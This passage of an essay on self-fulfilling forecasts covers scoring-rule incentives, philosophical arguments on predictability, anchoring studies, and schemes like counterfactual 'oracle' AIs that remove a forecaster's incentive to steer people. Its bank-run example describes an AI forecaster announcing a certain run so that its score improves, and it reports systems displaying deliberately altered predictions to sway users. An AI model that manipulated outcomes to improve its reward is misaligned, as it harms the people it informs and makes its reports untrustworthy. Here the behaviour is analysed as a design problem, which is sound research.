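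The size of the distortion depends partly on how much the forecast influences the outcome. For squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the announced chance and the real one can't exceed the steepest slope of f times the announced chance's distance from 50%. The follower's slope is 0.5, so the gap can be at most 25 points. If her slope were 0.1, it could be at most 5 points.

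In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The chance of a run after a forecast of p is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. But an AI that minimizes expected squared error will announce that a run is certain. That forecast makes the chance of a run about 95% and gives an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%. The AI would therefore make a run very likely just to improve its score, even if it had no interest in ruining the bank.

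### Attempts to remove the incentive

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule for yes-or-no forecasts can bring the best-scoring announcement as close as desired to the real chance, provided there is a known limit on the slope of f. But such a rule has to attach hugely different stakes to different forecasts. It might pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small distortions, so this solution would not be available if Maya could also remain undecided.

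In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that standard scoring rules do not deter experts from manipulating outcomes. He constructed a simple class of rules that does, in a model that includes audits.

Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for the effects of the announcement. A training procedure can hold the verdicts from the last announcement fixed, adjust the forecast to fit them, and repeat. Under suitable conditions this leads to a self-consistent forecast, as in the table of followers and resisters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market can also come close to one if each trader has little influence on the market's forecast. When several forecasts are self-consistent, as with the conformist, neither method removes the forecast's effect on the verdict, but the choice among those forecasts would depend on the starting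 point or some other accident rather than on the forecaster's score.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster who randomizes can make calibrated forecasts even when f jumps. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, people accept 70% of the time when the forecast is 70%. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to tell the contrarian 49.9% or 50%. She accepts after hearing 49.9% and rejects after hearing 50%. Over many tosses she accepts half the time, and the average forecast is 49.95%.

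These forecasts look excellent if 49.9% and 50% are treated as nearly the same number, but each is about as badly calibrated as it could be when checked separately. As the gap between the two numbers shrinks, Perdomo's construction passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast, which excludes any test that separates the two numbers exactly.

The forecaster doesn't even need to know f. Perdomo uses an existing algorithm called K29, which works roughly as follows:

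1. For each possible forecast, look back at earlier forecasts and calculate how far each outcome was above or below its forecast.
2. Add up these differences, giving more weight to earlier forecasts that were similar to the one under consideration and that concerned similar people.
3. Announce a forecast for which the total is zero. If even a forecast of 100% has a positive total, announce 100%. If even 0% has a negative total, announce 0%.

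The forecaster can get a single method that is approximately calibrated for new people by choosing at random among the forecasting rules the algorithm used along the way. The method's calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people observed.

However, calibrated forecasts can be less accurate. Perdomo gives an example in which the real chance is one point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. The calibrated method alternates between 50% and a slightly higher number, for a squared error of about 0.25. Announcing 0% or 100% would have an error of only 0.01, because the outcome would nearly always match. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should use its power to steer outcomes. That might be acceptable for a video site, but a forecast that decides Maya's verdict for her defeats the purpose of finding out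 what she thinks of an argument.

### Predictions the person can't believe

Philosophers have debated whether reflexive predictions show that human choices are unpredictable in principle. The physicist and neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that people can't correctly believe certain predictions of their own choices, even if an onlooker can. Suppose an onlooker has a perfect description of Maya's brain next Monday, calculated on the assumption that she never sees it. The onlooker can correctly believe the description, but if Maya read and believed it, her brain would change and the description would no longer be accurate.

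According to Scriven, MacKay concluded that there is no single true account of the choice. This doesn't seem to follow, because the onlooker's description is conditional on Maya not reading it. The fixed-point result also limits the argument when the prediction is only a probability. The follower would be right to believe a forecast of 60%, but not one of 100%.

Scriven argues for a different conclusion, that in some cases nobody can even make a correct prediction in private. His argument, with Maya as the person whose choice someone is trying to predict, is as follows:

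1. Maya can choose either option, and she values proving the predictor wrong more than she values getting her preferred option. If one option is worth 10 to her and the other 7, surprising the predictor must be worth more than 3.
2. She knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out what follows from it.
3. Suppose this information correctly implies that she will choose the first option. She will work this out and choose the second, so the implication was false after all.
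4. The same reasoning applies to the second option. So the predictor's information either implies something false or doesn't imply any prediction.

In Scriven's words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Anticipating the person's defiance and reversing the prediction doesn't help, because the person can work out the reversed prediction too.

One objection is that a predictor who knew everything about Maya would know what she was bound to do. Scriven responds with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses aloud which way he will turn his head, and he turns it the other way. An all-knowing predictor might have announced the opposite direction, but with two options there is a 50% chance that it would have announced the same one. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched what an all-knowing predictor would have announced is less than one in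 a thousand.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that Scriven's argument depends on a hidden premise that both the predictor and Maya can finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate enough to predict Maya, who is calculating what the predictor will say, and Maya has to calculate enough to repeat the predictor's work. Each one's task therefore gets longer as the other does more.

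Suppose Maya and the predictor each need at least one more step than the other uses. If the predictor has 1,000 steps, Maya needs 1,001, but then the predictor needs 1,002, so they can't both have enough. The prediction is correct if only the predictor finishes. If only Maya finishes, the predictor has to guess, though with more computing power it would have predicted correctly.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be someone able to avoid its predictions. Scriven needs the stronger claim that there could be someone able to avoid the predictions of every possible predictor. Lloyd's diagonal argument supports only the weaker claim. Scriven could instead imagine that Maya has no limit on her calculations and postpones her choice until she finishes them. But the predictor could then be unlimited too, and unless they can both finish, they would calculate forever.

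If the predictor tells Maya the forecast, the predictor can no longer rely on her being unable to work it out. But neither side doubted that a person can falsify a yes-or-no prediction once she is told it. Scriven's argument for anything stronger requires Maya to work out a prediction she hasn't been told, which she probably can't do if it rests on data from thousands of other people.

### The paradox of predictability

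Later philosophers have turned this dispute into a puzzle about determinism. In a deterministic universe, the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one moment fix everything that happens later. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew both and could therefore predict everything. But a simple machine can falsify any prediction it receives about what it will do, for instance by lighting a lamp if the prediction typed into it is "off" and leaving the lamp dark if the prediction is "on". *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) examines what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its prediction to such a machine.

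Some philosophers take the puzzle to show that a deterministic universe can be fundamentally unpredictable, and use this to argue that determinism leaves room for free will. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues instead that the puzzle has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. Takács (2025) argues that no physical agent can predict its own future states, even if deterministic processes govern it entirely.

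The lamp itself doesn't seem to support the claim of general unpredictability. For the lamp, f("on") is "off" and f("off") is "on", so no announcement is self-consistent, but anyone can say what the lamp will do after each input. An onlooker who knows which word the intelligence will type can predict the lamp perfectly. The intelligence may also have trouble predicting its own typing, but that problem of self-prediction would arise with or without the lamp. Maya's predictor isn't predicting itself and doesn't have to tell her the result.

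### Whether finding f takes more replication

To make a private forecast, the predictor needs one number, Maya's chance of accepting the argument if she hears no forecast. To find a self-consistent public forecast, the predictor may also have to know how she would respond to many possible announcements. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers this a serious obstacle in Grunberg and Modigliani's market. The forecaster there has to know how the whole market works and how much suppliers will trust the forecast, because the correct public forecast depends on that trust. A correct forecast might therefore exist that nobody can find.

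Scriven was more optimistic about elections. A forecaster needs to know how people would vote without a forecast and how they respond to forecasts, and Scriven thought their responses were only a little harder to find out.

In one simple case, the predictor can announce the private forecast without knowing how strongly, or in which direction, forecasts move Maya. Suppose she has a 60% chance of accepting if she hears no forecast, and that hearing one moves this chance towards or away from the announced number by a fixed fraction of the gap between them. Announcing 60% then leaves her chance at 60%, whatever the fraction, so the private forecast is already self-consistent. This fails if hearing any forecast at all affects her, for instance because she dislikes being studied.

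In other cases, the predictor could announce different numbers to people who resemble Maya and see how many accept the argument. Estimating the acceptance rate for one number with a standard error of three percentage points takes about 280 people. Testing every multiple of 10% from 0% to 100% would take around 3,000 people, but if f is a straight line, two announcements and about 560 people might be enough. This takes more work than a private forecast, but the predictor still doesn't have to follow anyone's reasoning.

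Errors in estimating f don't build up either. If the predictor's estimate of f is never off by more than five points, a forecast that is self-consistent under that estimate will be within five points of Maya's real chance after she hears it, which is no worse than a private forecast with a five-point error. The announcement may still change her verdict. For example, if the follower's real response is 0.3 + 0.5p but the predictor estimates 0.35 + 0.5p, the predictor announces 70%, which raises her chance from 60% to 65%.

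A predictor who relies on copies of Maya would have to tell each copy a forecast before its week begins. The predictor could start with 50%, then try 75% if more than half the copies accept or 25% if fewer do, and keep halving the range. If f is continuous, seven rounds locate a self-consistent forecast to within one percentage point, assuming each round includes enough copies to measure the acceptance rate reliably. Replication would therefore take at least seven times as much computation as for a private forecast, but the copies wouldn't have to be more detailed.

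Prediction gets harder if Maya thinks about where the forecast came from. She might suspect that the predictor chose 60% because it would remain true after she heard it, and wonder what she would have done otherwise. A step-by-step replication of her week would then have to include her reasoning about the predictor. If she could reproduce the predictor's whole calculation, the two would be back in the race that Lewis and Richardson describe. A survey of how people respond to forecasts avoids that race because it records only which number each person heard and which verdict they gave, but it would have to include people as suspicious as Maya.

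## How people change their verdicts on hearing a prediction

If Maya's chance of accepting the argument changes smoothly with the number she hears, the predictor can announce a forecast that stays accurate after she hears it. This doesn't settle how she should respond to a forecast, or how people actually respond. Suppose a predictor with an excellent record tells her on Monday, before she has thought about the argument, that she has a 70% chance of accepting it by the end of the week. She could ignore the forecast, adopt the predicted verdict at once, or treat the forecast as evidence and still think the argument through.

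### Treating a future self as an expert

The forecast is evidence about which verdict the reasons support. By next Monday Maya will have read more and considered more objections. If she trusts the judgment she will have then, learning what it is likely to be gives her a reason to move towards it now.

Van Fraassen (1995) defends a general version of this idea, the reflection principle, which he had proposed in an earlier paper. Let P₀(A) be a person's present confidence in a claim A, and P₁(A) their confidence at some later time. The principle requires that P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r. For example, on the assumption that they will be 80% confident in A next week, they should be 80% confident in it now. Their present confidence should therefore equal the average of their possible future levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

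Suppose Maya expects to be 80% confident that compulsory voting would reduce polarization if she ends up accepting the argument, and 30% confident if she ends up rejecting it. Once she hears the forecast that she is 70% likely to accept it, her confidence in the claim should be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. She can adopt this level before examining any of the premises.

Philosophers have often defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose Maya is 50% confident of A today but certain that she will be 80% confident next Monday. Today she would accept 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Next Monday she would buy it back for 80 cents. She would lose 30 cents whether or not A is true, and she could have predicted the loss today.

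The standard exception is Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would take away his good judgment. Even if he foresees that he will believe it is safe to steer towards the rocks, he shouldn't believe it now. Forgetting is another exception. Maya knows what she ate tonight and will be unsure of it in a year, but that gives her no reason to be unsure now. The betting argument applies to Ulysses too, so a guaranteed loss isn't enough to show that a person's present beliefs are unreasonable. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs separates betting losses that reveal incoherent beliefs from those that reveal only self-doubt, and argues that a suitably qualified version of the principle survives the counterexamples. Van Fraassen's 1995 defence doesn't use the betting argument.

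According to *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013), most philosophers agree that the principle, read as a claim about whose judgment to trust, doesn't apply to people who fall short of ideal rationality. Maya is one of those people, but she can still ask whether next week will make her judgment better or worse. It will probably improve if she spends the week with good sources and patient friends, but it may not if she spends it among colleagues who all take one side.

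Spohn (2023) restates the principle for empirical claims only, leaving out abstract and formal ones. The principle therefore covers only part of Maya's verdict. Whether polarization would fall is an empirical question, but she also has to decide whether the premises support the conclusion and whether a fall in polarization would justify compulsion.

A person who hears a forecast of her own verdict has to know which kind of forecast it is before she can treat it as evidence about the argument. A forecast of what she would conclude without being told is such evidence. A self-consistent forecast, which remains accurate after she hears it, may largely reflect her own tendency to follow forecasts. For example, a conformist will probably accept an argument about compulsory voting if she hears that her chance of accepting it is 90%, and reject it if she hears 10%, so she learns almost nothing about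 compulsory voting from either number.

She could also count the same consideration twice. Suppose the forecast is low, at 30%, because the predictor expects her to think of an objection about fines. Hearing it on Monday lowers her confidence. If she thinks of the objection on Thursday and lowers her confidence by as much as she would have without the forecast, her confidence will be too low.

### A verdict that doesn't rest on the argument

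The philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge suggests an objection to adopting the predicted verdict. When someone asks Maya whether she believes turnout would rise, she normally answers by thinking about turnout, not about herself. Moran calls this transparency in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), and says that answering this way is legitimate only insofar as her reasons for and against the claim determine what she believes.

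If Maya answers "Do I accept this argument?" by consulting a forecast, she treats her verdict as an outsider would, as a fact about a voter. She might then think "I accept the argument, but I can't see that it gives any reason to make voting compulsory." This resembles Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it" even though both halves could be true.

Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has resolved to quit and then, near the tables, wonders whether his resolution will hold. He can consult his past record like any forecaster, but the resolution lasts only as long as he keeps endorsing it, and what gives him reason to endorse it is his reasons for quitting, not his record. Similarly, the predictor expected Maya to spend the week weighing the argument. If she just waits for the predicted verdict to arrive, she never does the weighing that the forecast assumed.

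One can reply that people reasonably take an expert's word for things they can't check, and that Maya's later self is a sort of expert. This seems right for the claim about polarization. But if Maya adopts the predicted verdict, she doesn't know which premises it depends on. If a newspaper reports that the main turnout study was wrong, she can't tell whether to change her mind.

Moran accepts that people sometimes ought to take an outside view of themselves, and he treats transparency as a standard they can fail to meet. He agrees with Jane Heal's example of a person who is asked to take on a burdensome task and considers an earlier failure when deciding whether they can be trusted with it. Heal also objects that factors beyond our control form many of our opinions. Moran accepts this too, and says he needs only the claim that people can sometimes reach a conclusion by assessing the reasons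 for it.

Corbi (2007) argues that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between deliberating and observing oneself takes place within deliberation. If so, Maya can use a forecast as part of her deliberation. When she is told that she will probably reject an argument she finds convincing, she can look for an objection she has missed and judge it on its merits.

If she adopts the forecast on Monday and never returns to the question, her answer isn't a considered verdict, even if it matches the one she would have reached. If the protocol lets her hear the forecast and she then spends the week on the argument, her verdict is considered, though she reached it under different conditions from someone who heard no forecast. Researchers could look for people who simply adopted the forecast by telling them afterwards that it was a random number and seeing who changes their mind. The test would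 miss some cases, because people tend to keep beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was fake.

### Ratings given beside a predicted rating

Recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, are a good way to test how people respond to predictions of their own judgments, because they predict how each user will rate an item.

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues had people re-rate films while showing them predicted ratings, some of which the researchers had altered. People's ratings moved towards the prediction shown, whether or not it was accurate. Users could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, said in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* that deliberately false predictions give a system some influence in the short term but lose users' trust in the long term. Maya's response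 to a predictor's first forecast may therefore be a poor guide to her response to its twentieth.

These people had already seen the films, so they could have relied on memory. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments, in two of which people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. People's ratings still shifted towards the predicted ones. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen.

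Researchers usually measure this by raising some of the system's real predictions by one star, lowering others by one star, and leaving the rest unchanged. Adomavicius and colleagues define "rating drift" as the person's rating minus the system's original prediction. If the system predicts three stars but displays four, and the person gives 3.4, the drift is 0.4. Comparing the drift after raised and lowered predictions separates the effect of the display from ordinary forecasting errors.

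The pull also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would have given a joke three stars, sees a prediction of four, and gives it three and a half. The prediction now seems wrong by only half a star, but it would have been wrong by a full star if the person hadn't seen it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), who studied ways of displaying ratings to reduce the bias, warn in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that the system then uses the distorted ratings to make its next predictions. A predictor that learns from Maya's past verdicts would have the same problem if she had heard predictions before giving those verdicts.

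The same small shift in ratings can change many yes-or-no verdicts or few. Suppose people rate an argument from 0 to 100 and accept it if their rating is above 50, that ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and that hearing a forecast raises every rating by five points. If the average rating was 50 before the forecast, acceptance rises from 50% to about 60%. If it was 10, acceptance rises from about 2% to 4%. So a forecast should change the most verdicts among people who were close to undecided.

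Considered verdicts may move less than film ratings, since rating a film takes seconds and Maya has a week to forget the number. The forecast may also affect what people report more than what they think. But it could influence her all week by changing what she reads. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment on a film site that asks people what they expect of films they haven't seen, which helps separate the effect of drawing attention to a film from the effect of changing someone's opinion of it. An experiment on arguments could likewise record whether a forecast changed what people read or only how they judged it.

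### Choosing after an AI has made its prediction

A prediction can also affect people before they see it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people. They told participants that an AI had predicted their choice, but revealed the prediction only after they had chosen.

Most participants played a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone. In the comparison groups, a random device determined the contents of Box B. Another study used everyday scenarios. In one, a company has made job offers only to candidates it predicted wouldn't interview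 elsewhere, and the participant must decide whether to accept another interview.

These are the shares of choices that gave up the sure gain:

| | No prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First boxes study | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| Second boxes study, no interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| Second boxes study, with interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Everyday scenarios | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

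The AI made no actual predictions. In the interactive version, a chatbot asked people about things like their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, then claimed to have predicted what they would do. This had no more effect than simply telling people that an AI had made a prediction. In the everyday scenarios, human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI, so the effect isn't specific to machines.

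People who knew more about AI and people who were more willing to take risks gave up the sure gain more often. Beliefs about free will and feelings about AI were unrelated to this choice. Naito and Shirado suggest that participants treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted, so taking only Box B seemed to indicate that the box was full.

That can't be the whole explanation. On average, participants thought the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, even someone who reasons this way should expect $1.86 (0.62 × $3) from Box B alone and $2.14 ($1 + 0.38 × $3) from both boxes. Taking Box B alone pays better only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Some participants may have estimated its accuracy to be higher than that, but those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates.

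In the final study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and over time more of them did. The money alone could explain this shift, because they kept learning that Box B was empty. In the last round, 30.6% still took only Box B. For the others, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and the share who did stayed about the same. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed.

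Maya's situation differs from these experiments because nothing she wants depends on the predictor's forecast. The experiments are better evidence about someone who knows that an employer or university has already acted on a forecast of what they will conclude.

### How much people resist

There is much less evidence that people move away from forecasts. Such evidence would have to show that people told "you will accept" accept less often than similar people told nothing. The participants who took both boxes don't provide it, because they didn't know what the AI had predicted and so couldn't defy it. They also tended to describe their choice as independent of the prediction, which suggests they were more indifferent to it than defiant.

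In the final boxes study, people who saw the AI predict "only Box B" every time could have proved it wrong and earned an extra dollar by taking both boxes. The share who took only Box B didn't fall significantly, though some people may have switched to both boxes while others switched back.

A minority of people in the rating experiments could also have moved away from the forecast without this showing in the average results. To find them, researchers could show each person high forecasts for some arguments and low ones for others, chosen at random, and check whose verdicts consistently go the other way. People may also resist a forecast about their politics more than one about a film, because being predictable may feel like an insult to their independence, but neither set of experiments tested this.

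### Sealing the forecast

The simplest precaution is to seal the forecast until Maya has given her verdict. She can't adjust her verdict towards or away from a forecast she hasn't seen, and she can open it afterwards to check the predictor's record. But a sealed forecast can't help her decide. If the predictor expects her to discover a serious objection on Thursday, she still has to find it herself.

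Sealing a forecast also gives its holder an advantage. A campaign can send Maya one more leaflet if the forecast puts her close to accepting the argument, or leave her alone if it expects her to accept anyway. She can't allow for this or object to it, because she hasn't seen the forecast. An independent party could hold the forecast, but then Maya has to trust that party.

Sealing the forecast does not always prevent a reaction either, as the boxes studies show. If Maya knows that a forecast exists and that something she cares about depends on it, she may change her behaviour without seeing the number. Hiding the forecast's existence would avoid this, but it would give the holder an even larger advantage and leave Maya no chance to refuse.

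### Forecasting what she would conclude if never told

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a forecast that people can read but that the forecaster has no incentive to use to influence them. They designed it for an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions, but a human forecaster could use the same scheme. Applied to Maya, it works as follows:

1. The forecaster gives a number, o, for her chance of accepting the argument.
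2. A random draw then decides, say with a probability of 10%, to hide the number from everybody.
3. If the draw hides it, Maya spends her week thinking, and an automatic system scores o against her verdict.
4. Otherwise, the forecaster receives a score of zero whatever happens, and Maya reads the number.

Let F be 1 if she accepts and 0 if she rejects, and let E be the event that the draw hides the forecast o. The forecaster's reward is S(F, o) if E happens and zero otherwise, where S is a rule that rewards honest forecasts, such as negative squared error. The best forecast is therefore o = P(F = 1 | E), her chance of accepting if nobody reads the forecast. The forecaster gains nothing by steering her, because its reward depends on the forecast only when she hasn't heard it.

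But the forecast can be wrong once she reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast for that company, which would come true if published, is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

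The scheme also requires that some people not see the forecast. If 1,000 people take part and the draw hides the forecast from 100 of them, only those 100 verdicts count towards the score, and those people lose whatever help the forecast would have given.

The people whose verdicts are being predicted also mustn't get a forecast elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the draw has hidden the first one's answer. If Maya would do this, the first oracle is predicting what she will conclude after hearing the second. It would be hard to stop people from doing this if such forecasts became easy to get.

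### Announcing a self-consistent forecast

A self-consistent forecast has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It stays accurate after Maya hears it, but it may change her verdict. Take the follower from the earlier example, whose chance of accepting is 0.3 + 0.5p after she hears a forecast of p, and suppose her chance is 50% if she hears nothing:

| | What she hears | Her chance of accepting |
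|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecast | Nothing | 50% |
| Forecast of her verdict if never told | 50% | 55% |
| Self-consistent forecast | 60% | 60% |

The self-consistent forecast is the more accurate of the two she hears, but it moves her twice as far from the verdict she would have reached alone. The predictor must also learn how she responds to forecasts, and may have to choose among several self-consistent numbers. If its pay depends on accuracy, it has an incentive to announce a different number.

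The predictor could tell her both numbers: "You would have had a 50% chance if I had said nothing, and you have a 60% chance now that you've heard this." She could then see how much of the forecast comes from her reaction to it. But the extra information might change that reaction, so the predictor would have to recalculate the second number for someone who hears both.

Maya can also protect herself by writing down a provisional verdict and her reasons at the end of the week, before she opens the forecast. If the forecast differs from her verdict, she can take another day to look for whatever she missed. The forecast then comes too late to guide her reading, and she may be reluctant to revise a verdict she has already written down. But anyone can compare her two verdicts and see how much the forecast changed her mind.
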